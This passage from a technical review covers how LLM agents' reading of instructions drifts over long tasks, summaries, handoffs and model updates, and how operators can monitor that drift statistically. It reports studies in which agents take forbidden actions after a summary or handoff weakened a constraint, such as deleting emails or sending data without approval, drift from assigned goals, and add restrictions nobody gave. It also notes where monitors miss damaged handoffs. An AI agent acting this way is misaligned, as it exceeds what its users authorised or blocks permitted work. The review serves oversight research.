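- If the instruction ran the other way, so that "mouse" meant "letter", then "The letter eats crumbs" contradicted it and reversed its effect.
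- With that same instruction, "The mouse eats crumbs" weakened the redefinition without reversing it.

Without a redefinition, the added sentences had almost no effect. So a sentence that looks harmless when tested alone can undo an earlier definition. An employee who writes "I researched the flight and paid for it" might weaken the assistant's definition in the same way. However, the experiment covers only one model, uses odd substitutions and looks only at the next word. When language models rate pairs of uses for semantic change, their ratings may also depend on what else is in the prompt. Giving the model each pair in a fresh prompt would avoid that.

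An agent is not always at fault when its action doesn't match the written definition. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) lists two other causes of mismatches in annotation: a codebook that does not specify the relevant distinction and a doubtful reference label. For example, if the company's definition states only that research excludes purchases, it is unclear whether the assistant may hold a seat for free.

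### Asking the agent what the word means

Asking the assistant for its definition of "research" every week would take far less work than running hundreds of test requests, but it would work only if the definition matches the assistant's behaviour.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when producing an example to specification, and equally often when editing one. When deciding whether a given example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 27% of the time (reported as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing). GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme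 correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models whether examples they had just produced were real examples of the concept. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, so such inconsistency may be less common in newer models. However, models still sometimes fail to apply what they know. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model identified what characters in a story knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to use this to predict or judge their behaviour. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) found a similar gap between the safety rules that four models stated for themselves and what they did,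 with average consistency ranging from 0.245 to 0.800.

Other evidence suggests that a model's definition of a word can still help predict how it will apply that word. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine models what makes content toxic and measured how close each answer was to the definition behind each of six datasets. Models with closer definitions labelled the data more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets, which accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation. When the models were given a definition from a different dataset, their labels shifted but their stated confidence did not fall, so asking them how confident they were did not reveal the mismatch.

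In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on thousands of choices, such as between two flats, that followed randomly generated preferences the training data never stated. In separate conversations, the models then reported how much weight they gave to each feature, and these reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights implied by their choices. Reports from the untrained models were almost unrelated to those weights, so common sense about such choices cannot explain the result. Training on correct reports raised the correlation to about 0.75.

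These studies compare definitions with behaviour across models, concepts or preferences. None of them tested whether one agent's definition changes when its behaviour does, which is what an operator needs to know. The closest evidence comes from Geng and colleagues, who found that stated beliefs sometimes moved much less than behaviour and sometimes more. A new definition of "research" is therefore a good reason to run the test on actions, but an unchanged definition is weak evidence that nothing has shifted. Mancoridis and colleagues' results also suggest that even a correct definition can tell the operator little about what the agent will do next.

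### When the instruction leaves the choice open

The instruction "research flights" is unclear about whether the assistant may buy a ticket. If the assistant bought nothing in March, it correctly guessed what the company wanted.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out, and how long those guesses last. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and wrote prompts that stated some and left out others. For travel advice, a requirement might be to warn travellers about the weather. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement almost every time. Models were much better at guessing requirements about format (70.7%) than those that apply only in certain situations (22.9%). A rule such as "buy only after someone has approved the price" belongs to the latter group.

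The models' guesses at unstated requirements were less stable across updates than their compliance with stated ones. Within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce output that was easy to skim. A developer who relied on skimmable output would have seen the behaviour change without editing the prompt.

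Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them, so stating every requirement is not a solution either. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Yang and colleagues recommend monitoring all the important requirements but stating only those that a particular model doesn't meet by default. For the travel assistant, though, a rule against purchases is worth stating even if the current model never breaks it, because a single unwanted purchase costs money.

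Running the same instruction several times could reveal an unclear word if the assistant's interpretation varied between runs. If "research" were ambiguous, for example, the assistant might sometimes list flights and sometimes book them. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested whether unclear instructions produce this kind of variation in programming tasks. It used 378 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, in versions that earlier researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote ten programs for each problem. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same results on all the test inputs.

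All ten programs were indistinguishable for 50.3% to 73.0% of the problems, depending on the model and the type of flaw. They often agreed on the wrong reading. For example, one problem in the original benchmark asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude consistently returned the largest number, but the tests show that the author wanted the largest whole number. The programs agreed on a wrong answer for 10% to 16% of the original problems and 23% to 55% of the flawed ones.

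This also causes failures in systems that ask the user a question only when their samples disagree. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, such a system wrote a wrong program without asking a question for between 11% and 49.7% of the flawed tasks, depending on the benchmark. Agreement between samples therefore does not show that a word was clear.

Ten samples are also too few to rule out a less common reading. If k independent runs all agree, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a different result is below

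1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If a behavior never appears in ten runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 26%. An assistant that books a flight in one run out of five would produce a list in all ten runs about 11% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would raise the cost of testing Claude on the 378 problems from $13 to $391. Raising the temperature to vary the samples more reduced agreement on wrong answers only modestly.

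This kind of agreement is less of an obstacle to detecting change. If ten runs produced lists of flights in March and ten made bookings in June, the operator would see a shift even if "research" had always been ambiguous. To check beforehand whether the word is ambiguous, the operator could ask several employees whether researching a flight includes holding a seat, or give the same requests to models from different providers and see whether they interpret the word differently.

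## Experiments on long tasks, summaries and handoffs

On a long task, an agent may act on an instruction hours after receiving it. By then its context holds many of its own earlier actions, and it may be working from a summary instead of the original text. Suppose the company has also told the travel assistant to "get approval before booking", and after a long session the assistant books a flight that nobody approved. The instruction may be *lost*, because the assistant's notes no longer mention approval. It may be *weakened*, because the notes describe approval as a formality for later. Or the instruction may be intact, but the assistant *reapplies* it, for example by taking an employee's "looks good" about a list of fares as approval to buy.

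Weakening and reapplication are shifts in interpretation, but loss is not, because the assistant has no word left to interpret. Putting the sentence back should fix a loss, but it may do little once the assistant reads the sentence differently.

### Long histories with the instruction still in place

Arike and colleagues kept the instruction in the agent's context throughout, so losing the instruction can't explain their results. The agent managed a simulated investment fund and traded once a quarter. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock suited either that goal or a competing one (profit, in this example), so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

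In one setting, news reports and emails from stakeholders argued for the competing goal without ever ordering the agent to adopt it. In another, the system prompt told the agent to pursue the competing goal first, as a step towards the main one, and to switch back once it had met a stated target. The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had the same goal, an empty portfolio and no pressure:

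drift = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its goal. If the share is 80% in the baseline and 60% in the test, the drift is 0.2. The baseline serves the same purpose as the control measurements for word change. However, an operator should not copy how the score is calculated, because the researchers set negative differences to zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs. An agent that did not drift at all would still score about 0.04 on average if the differences were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging first would avoid this.

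The four models, all from 2024, drifted from both the profit goal and the low-emissions goal. Under pressure, with a prompt that only stated the goal, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. Switching back from a temporary goal was harder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on this measure in all 240 runs with a switch, some of which had more than 90,000 tokens of history.

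The agents more often failed to sell the old stocks than bought the wrong new ones. A travel assistant could likewise stop buying tickets but fail to release the seats it had already reserved. A log records only what an agent did, so an operator would notice this failure only by checking the log against a list of expected actions.

Arike and colleagues also tested why a long history causes drift. When they replaced the first phase with a single message of one token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower in most cases, so length alone explains little. When they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless text, drift rose with the number of replies. The agents seemed to continue the pattern of their earlier replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call it only suggestive. If it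 is right, thirty past bookings would affect how the assistant reads "research" more than thirty pages of other text would.

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with seven models or model variants from 2025, and all stayed at or close to zero drift for 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a harder test, after 32 quarters of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

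All the takeovers under pressure started from one GPT-4o mini run, so another history might have given a different ranking. A smaller experiment, in which agents decided the order of patients in a simulated emergency room, suggested that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting. Still, replacing the travel assistant's model may not remove a shift if the new model receives the old one's history. To check, the operator could run the new model on the same requests with and without that history.

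Editing the instruction may not be enough either. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the new goal, but the standard version and Qwen3-235B mostly went on maximising profit. Their behaviour is the reverse of specification drift because it stayed mostly the same after the instruction changed.

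Part of the measured drift came from the ambiguous word "budget". Some agents put each quarter's new money into the right stocks but kept their old ones, as if "budget" meant only new money. When the prompt stated that the budget included stocks already held, GPT-5 mini followed its goal consistently, which it had not done before. Most other models changed little. GPT-5 mini may have interpreted "budget" narrowly from the first quarter, in which case its original score reflects the ambiguity rather than a shift in interpretation. Only a measurement from early in the run could distinguish the two.

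### The same requirements reached by different routes

People often revise their instructions. An employee might ask the assistant to book the cheapest flight and then write, "Actually, just research flights for now." The assistant should then do what it would have done if the employee had asked only for research.

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on five tasks taken from real software projects. Each task had several message histories that ended in the same requirements. The direct history stated the requirements once. The others repeated them, spread them over several messages, replaced an earlier rule or withdrew a temporary one. The agent saw the whole history before starting, worked on a fresh copy of the code and had to pass the same hidden tests. In one task, a program had to raise an error if a required password or key was missing. One agent's history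 first asked for the old behaviour and then explicitly replaced that request with the new rule, but the agent kept the old behaviour. It could still see the new rule, so the error was not due to missing information.

The route made almost no difference on average. Agents passed 78.8% of the time with the direct history and 78.7% with the others. But in 100 sets of runs, the agent passed with the direct history and had valid results for all four other histories. In 35 of those sets, it failed with at least one of the four. Wu and colleagues conclude that a stable average can hide sensitivity to the route.

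However, chance could explain much of that figure, because agents do not produce the same program every time. An agent that failed 10% of the time regardless of the history would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of failing at least once in four further attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this randomness but do not report how often an agent that passed with the direct history failed when it tried the direct history again. Revision is also unlikely to be the main cause, because the history that only repeated the requirements produced the most failures, 19 compared with 8 for the one that replaced a rule. An operator who copies the test should also run the direct instruction five times and compare the number of failures.

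### Rules that summaries leave out

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When a long session nearly fills it, most agent software asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what the summaries omit. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. They had to follow three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarising prompt included a request for constraints that should persist. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a dropped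 rule is not restored.

GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Only runs with many compactions contribute to the later points of the rising average. If those runs came mainly from the GPT models, which omitted more rules, some of the rise reflects a change in the mix of models.

An operator who watched only the results would not have noticed the loss, because scores on this benchmark stayed about the same whether the software compacted early or late. The loss also did not explain why some agents broke the rules, since they had started doing so before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to write it down.

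They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of the constraints: 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. The agent can recover what it is building from its files, but instructions on how to work often exist only in the conversation. For the travel assistant, the destination and dates may also be in a calendar, while "get approval before booking" may be in only one message. The safest place for such an instruction is the system prompt, which the software in this study supplied again after each compaction.

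In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that an agent can break a constraint after a summary drops it. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a message that asked it to continue but did not authorise deletions led it to delete emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the constraint in 28 of those 30.

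Their figures also help distinguish loss of the constraint from reapplication. The constraint was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%). When the summary kept the constraint, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 sessions (8%). When the researchers restated the constraint after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The agent had the constraint in its context in those 13 sessions, so loss doesn't fully explain the deletions. The summary may have contributed, because in at least one session it changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting emails.

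In a larger test, the researchers inserted constraints into long conversations, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average, much less than the 81% that Salle and colleagues found in real sessions. The models that wrote the summaries were mostly small, and many of the conversations were artificial. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a model could reasonably have treated a constraint in the first as irrelevant to the last. But summaries of coding sessions with constraints from real bug reports and feature requests did little better, keeping at most 28.6%. The summaries most often dropped constraints on how to reach an answer.

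Marking constraints as important helped somewhat: one model kept 38% of them, up from 24%. Adding a separate small model worked much better. It listed any constraints in each user message and attached the list to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them.

Repeated summarising causes much of the loss when agents hand work to one another. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), eight agents took turns playing one round each of a small text game with hidden rules, and each left a 300-character note for the next. They learned less than a single agent that kept its whole history. Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of earlier rounds, while keeping the notes the same length. On the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 70% of the loss for one of the two strongest models and 82% for the other. Facts stated correctly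 in one note were still correct in the next almost 90% of the time, but facts missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time.

These agents had to discover the rules, whereas an agent with an instruction has been told them, so the effects may differ in size for that agent. Losses would still accumulate with repeated copying. If each summary keeps an instruction with probability 0.9 and no later summary restores it, about 35% of instructions remain after ten summaries. An operator should therefore compare each summary with the original instruction, because comparing it with the previous summary would show only the latest small change.

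### Rules that remain but stop restricting action

A *handoff* passes work from one agent, or one stage of an agent's work, to the next through a written record. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens during a handoff to a requirement that an agent has already identified correctly. In their leading example, someone wants to send a document to an outside company before a deadline, but sending it requires a security review and the approval is missing. A reviewing agent notes this, but the handoff describes the approval as "a formality that will be completed after". The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway.

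The record still contains every fact, but the missing approval has changed from a reason to stop into a detail to deal with later. The study's main distinction is between a condition that still restricts action and one that is only mentioned.

The experiment used invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. For each one, the researchers fixed in advance which action was forbidden, what condition was missing, who could resolve it and what the agent could safely do meanwhile. One model call reviewed the case with full information, another wrote the handoff, and a third, which saw the handoff but not the full policy, chose an action. In all 1,296 cases the reviewer had identified the problem correctly and the permissions stayed the same, so any failure arose after the review. When the handoff included the requirement unchanged, no agent took a forbidden action.

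The researchers then had the handoff rewritten in five ways. Where they tried more than one version of a rewrite, the table shows the version that damaged the most handoffs.

| Rewriting | What the handoff does | Requirement lost or weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Shortens the record through several summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Plan assimilation | Puts a plan or deadline ahead of the requirement | 65.3% | 29.2% |
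| Convergence | Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Ownership deferral | Leaves the approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | Relies on an earlier approval or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |

The third column combines loss and weakening, but a breakdown of what was missing can roughly separate the two. Under convergence, 76.4% of handoffs failed to pass on a binding requirement, but only 37.5% omitted or weakened the missing condition itself. So at least 38.9% of handoffs still stated the condition and failed in some other way. Usually they omitted or weakened the statement that the action was blocked, though some may only have left out the safe alternative.

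For the restoration test, Sun and colleagues ran each of 64 damaged handoffs through two versions of the next agent. The agent recognised that something blocked the action in 6.2% of runs and took the forbidden action in 85.2%. They then restored the full description: that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could resolve it and what to do meanwhile. Recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden action fell to 0.0%. The restored version also recommended a safe action, but the result did not depend on this, since forbidden action stayed at zero when they left out the safe alternative and did not change the recommendation.

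In a related test, agents took the forbidden action 81.2% of the time when nothing was restored. Adding only the missing condition lowered this to 73.4%, while adding only the statement that the action was blocked lowered it to zero. Telling the next agent again that approval was missing did little, because the agent also needed to know that it had to stop without approval.

The size of these effects depends partly on the design. The next agent had instructions to trust the handoff, stop at an explicit block and continue if there was only a caveat. The rewritings were also meant to put pressure on the requirement, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary handoffs weaken a requirement. Results also varied by model. GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, although 22.7% of its handoffs were damaged, while the reasoning version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro took a forbidden action in 58.3%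 of cases.

A monitor that only counts forbidden actions can miss damaged handoffs entirely. Using the same 64 handoffs, Sun and colleagues told the next agent to check for visible authorisation before acting. The rate of forbidden action fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. Another agent that later received the same note without the instruction to check could still act on it. With light summarising, 25% of handoffs were damaged but there were no forbidden actions, even without a check.

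### Which measurements would notice

No one has run a word-change metric on these handoffs, so the answers in this table are inferences from how each measurement works.

| What the operator does | Lost | Weakened | Reapplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the notes for the word | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Scores uses with a sense-trained encoder | Has no uses to score | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
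| Scores uses with a general encoder | Has no uses to score | May detect it, along with any other rewording | May detect it if the agent's reports change |
| Labels each mention as restricting action or not | Has no mentions to label | Detects it | Misses it if the notes are intact |
| Asks the agent what it must do before acting | Detects it if the question does not supply the word | May detect it | Unreliable |
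| Counts actions on fixed requests | Detects it only if actions change | Detects it only if actions change | Detects it |

A sense-trained encoder will probably place "approval is required before sending" and "approval is a formality" close together, as with listing and booking flights, whichever metric the operator applies. A general encoder may separate them, but handoffs also differ from the original instruction in length and layout, which could also affect the measured distance. Comparing March handoffs with June handoffs would reduce that problem.

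Labelling looks more promising. A language model could label each mention of approval by whether the text requires the action to wait for it. The operator could then compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two months' labels. If approval was binding in every March handoff but in only 23% of June handoffs, which is the rate under ownership deferral, the divergence would be 0.57. Models seem able to make this judgement. When five models labelled 240 of the handoffs without information on how they had been produced, their labels matched the study's own scoring in 93% of the clear cases. The match was only 65% on whether the handoff identified who was responsible.

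After a wrong booking, restoring the original instruction can help find the cause. The operator returns a copy of the system to the moment before the booking, puts the original sentence back and reruns the task several times. If the bookings stop, the notes had probably lost or weakened the instruction, and reading them will show which. If the bookings continue, the assistant may be applying the instruction differently. This last conclusion needs care because, in the email experiment, restating the constraint left the misleading summary in place, and the agent had to choose between them. Replacing the summary's account of the task as well would give a cleaner test.

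### Rules that summaries add

Summaries can also contain rules that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, mentions OpenAI's reports of such summaries during training, including a case where a model followed restrictions that an earlier instance had invented. To measure how often this happens, Chu gave agents synthetic office and coding tasks, each with a hidden list of which actions were allowed, were forbidden or required approval. After compaction, the next instance saw only its system prompt and the summary.

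On new tasks, 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% by gpt-oss-20b contained a restriction that the record did not support. Unsupported permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because two AI readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Both models are small, but in exploratory checks two larger open-weight models had similar rates of unsupported restrictions (1.3% and 1.7%).

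An unsupported sentence in a summary does not necessarily change what the agent does. Chu tested this by rerunning tasks from the moment of compaction with the unsupported sentences replaced by neutral filler. On the tasks used to develop the method, this cut the share of runs in which the agent asked for confirmation from 98% to 59%. A test on new tasks, which Chu specified in advance, found no reliable effect. The agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the intact summary and 119 of 148 with the filler (p = 0.58). A follow-up planned after that result found a drop from 121 to 106 of 156 runs (p = 0.027), but the drop came mostly from one model and was no longer significant when Chu removed either of two groups of tasks. Another test specified in advance also found no significant effect (p = 0.11).

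Many of the restrictions on the new tasks had a different origin, which may explain the weak effect. The agent had asked for permission to act on the wrong target, such as a document with a slightly wrong name, and the system had refused. In the summary, that refusal became a general need for approval. Removing the sentence still left the next instance without information about which target was allowed. When Chu replaced the sentence with the correct permission, including the right target, requests for confirmation fell to 43 of 148 runs.

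False permissions seemed to matter more. Replacing them with filler reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, although Chu decided to pool those results only after seeing them. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48, and not significant. Of the 42 summaries with false permissions on new tasks, 18 came after someone had given approval and then withdrawn it. Some of these summaries kept the approval but omitted the withdrawal. The agent then acted without permission because it was missing that information, although its behaviour looks like a new reading of "approved".

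The invented restrictions are closer to reapplication. The system prompt said, "Some actions need approval", and that sentence remained after every compaction. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent had already connected approval with the restricted action in its reasoning before it wrote the summary, often as a guess. It was applying "some actions" to things the company allowed. Chu replaced the sentence with one that limited approval to actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. The new wording works only if the company has written down every action that needs approval. Otherwise, the agent might stop asking for approval it needs.

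## Repeated tests of the same model over time

An operator can give an agent the same request in March and again in June, with the same tools and the same list of fares, so a change in subject can't explain a change in behaviour. Linguists studying the English of 1850 can't question its writers and have only the surviving texts, which differ in subject and style as well as in word meaning. Repeated tests can still be hard to interpret, because an agent's answers vary even when nothing has changed, and the provider may have changed something without saying so.

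### Changes under a fixed model name

In an early comparison, Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. Facchini (2026) recounts in *Auditing a Moving Target* that they found large differences between the two months in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and that nobody had disclosed when or how the models had been updated.

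Facchini followed models over a longer period, testing them in September 2025 and again a year later. The models decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models audited in 2025, only one was still available under the same name through the same route. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about four fifths of its original size. Facchini distinguishes *version drift*, where the provider keeps the model but changes how it delivers it, for instance through new safety filters or default settings, from *product drift*, where the provider retires the model or offers a different one under the same name.

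*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measures how the form of a yes/no question affects a model's answers to moral dilemmas. Huang put matched questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and again seven weeks later in August, 768 trials in all, using a model name that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. With reasoning off, the effect of the printed order of the options fell from 0.176 to 0.091, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect. The effect of asking "do you oppose?" instead of "do you approve?" was 0.273 both times.

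The halving rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, although two larger comparisons gave similar falls of 41% to 48%. The unchanged figure, the approve/oppose effect with "yes" printed first, is the sum of an order effect and a word effect in Huang's decomposition, so the word effect may have grown to offset the fall in the order effect. This is only a possibility, because the order measure in this comparison is not quite the one in that sum. But an operator who tracks only a total score could miss two changes that cancel each other out.

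In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the trials that asked for a low level of reasoning, but in August it did so in none. It also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care. Huang could not identify the cause. According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights behind a model name stay fixed, but the surrounding software, such as request routing and safety classifiers, can change.

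The software that sends the request can be another source of change. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line client, in its default configuration, adds a 17,766-character system prompt and 30 tool descriptions to a question. Even at its minimum settings, it adds a short system message and a reminder. When comparing June with August, Huang used the same client and checked that the text it added differed only in dates and version numbers. The travel assistant's operator would need to save each request exactly as the model received it, because the effect of a client update could otherwise be mistaken for a new interpretation of "research".

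### How much an unchanged model varies

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are small, older models, and the count treats any difference in wording as a new answer, so it doesn't measure how often an agent's actions would differ.

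Repeatability also depends on the model. When Huang resent identical prompts after two to four weeks, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time, over 3 to 14 days, so an alarm threshold set for Sonnet 4.5 would trigger constantly on Luna.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts with a *null comparison*, in which the same model answers the same questions twice. Any difference between the two samples should be due to chance. A difference between two versions of the model counts as evidence only after this check. The method measures dispositions, such as a tendency to seek more resources than a task needs, but the same procedure would work for a tendency to book flights.

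Kaplan tested the open-weight models Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. The tests used 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each reply was acceptable. Kaplan ran the null comparison on 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the differences mostly cancelled out, leaving an average of 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

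The variation between samples also determines the smallest change the test can find. To detect a change 80% of the time with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors:

smallest detectable change ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

This was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, whose answers varied more. Halving it takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help little, since the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise. Adding wordings of the same question helps less than adding new questions, because answers to different wordings are similar. Kaplan therefore treated each question, with all its wordings, as one observation.

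To check that the test could detect a real change, Kaplan trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical answers, replacing a varying share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, compared with a copy trained only on correct answers.

| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
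|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct answers with reasoning on, but 30 points worse with reasoning off. Just 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off midway, hid about four fifths of the change.

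Together with Huang's finding, this suggests that an agent could also shift if a provider's software stops the model from reasoning on simple requests. The agent could then show tendencies that reasoning had suppressed, even though the weights and the instruction are unchanged. No one has shown this happening in a deployed agent, but an operator can easily record how much the agent reasons in each test, and run the tests with reasoning both on and off if the provider allows it.

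A null comparison run on a single afternoon can also underestimate how much results vary when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. For the travel assistant, the two samples should be as far apart in time as the tests the operator plans to compare. With a hosted model, however, nobody outside the provider knows whether the model stayed the same in between. The operator could run one null comparison within a day and another over several weeks. A much larger difference over several weeks would point either to variation between servers or to an unannounced change.

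### Checking every week

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. Repeating the test as new results arrive raises that chance. With five evenly spaced tests on a growing set of results, the false-alarm rate is about 14%, and with twenty it is about 25%. If the testing never stops, a false alarm is eventually certain.

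*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing gives false alarms, using simulated streams of scores from a monitoring system. A standard test that compared recent scores with a baseline after every new observation gave a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second dataset. In the first dataset, 16 of the 60 alarms that appeared to detect a change came before the change had happened.

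One solution treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose the operator knows that the assistant books a flight in 2% of test runs under "research", and wants to notice a rise to about 20%. They start with an imaginary stake of 1. A run that ends in a booking multiplies the stake by 0.20 / 0.02 = 10. A run without a booking multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82. If the rate is still 2%, the expected multiplier is

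0.02 × (0.20 / 0.02) + 0.98 × (0.80 / 0.98) = 1

so the bet is fair. A result called Ville's inequality says that a stake of 1 in a series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the betting goes on. The operator can therefore check after every run, raise an alarm at 20 and keep the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. If the booking rate really is 20% from the start, the alarm takes about ten runs.

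The guarantee depends on the baseline. Four bookings in 200 March runs give an estimate of 2%, but the true rate could easily be 4.5%. If so, the bets above would favour the bettor, so the stake would tend to grow even if nothing had changed. Betting against a baseline of 4.5% removes most of this risk, but detection then takes about 19 runs.

A long period without a shift makes a later shift slower to detect. In the original version of the bet, 100 runs at the old rate shrink the stake so much that it typically takes about 50 extra runs to recover after a shift. The operator could instead start a new stake every month and raise the alarm when a stake reaches 240, which keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm at 5%. A shift at the start of a month would then take about 18 runs to detect.

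Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to scores instead of yes/no outcomes. The original and current models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. For the original model's score b and the current model's score b′, the stake is multiplied by

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

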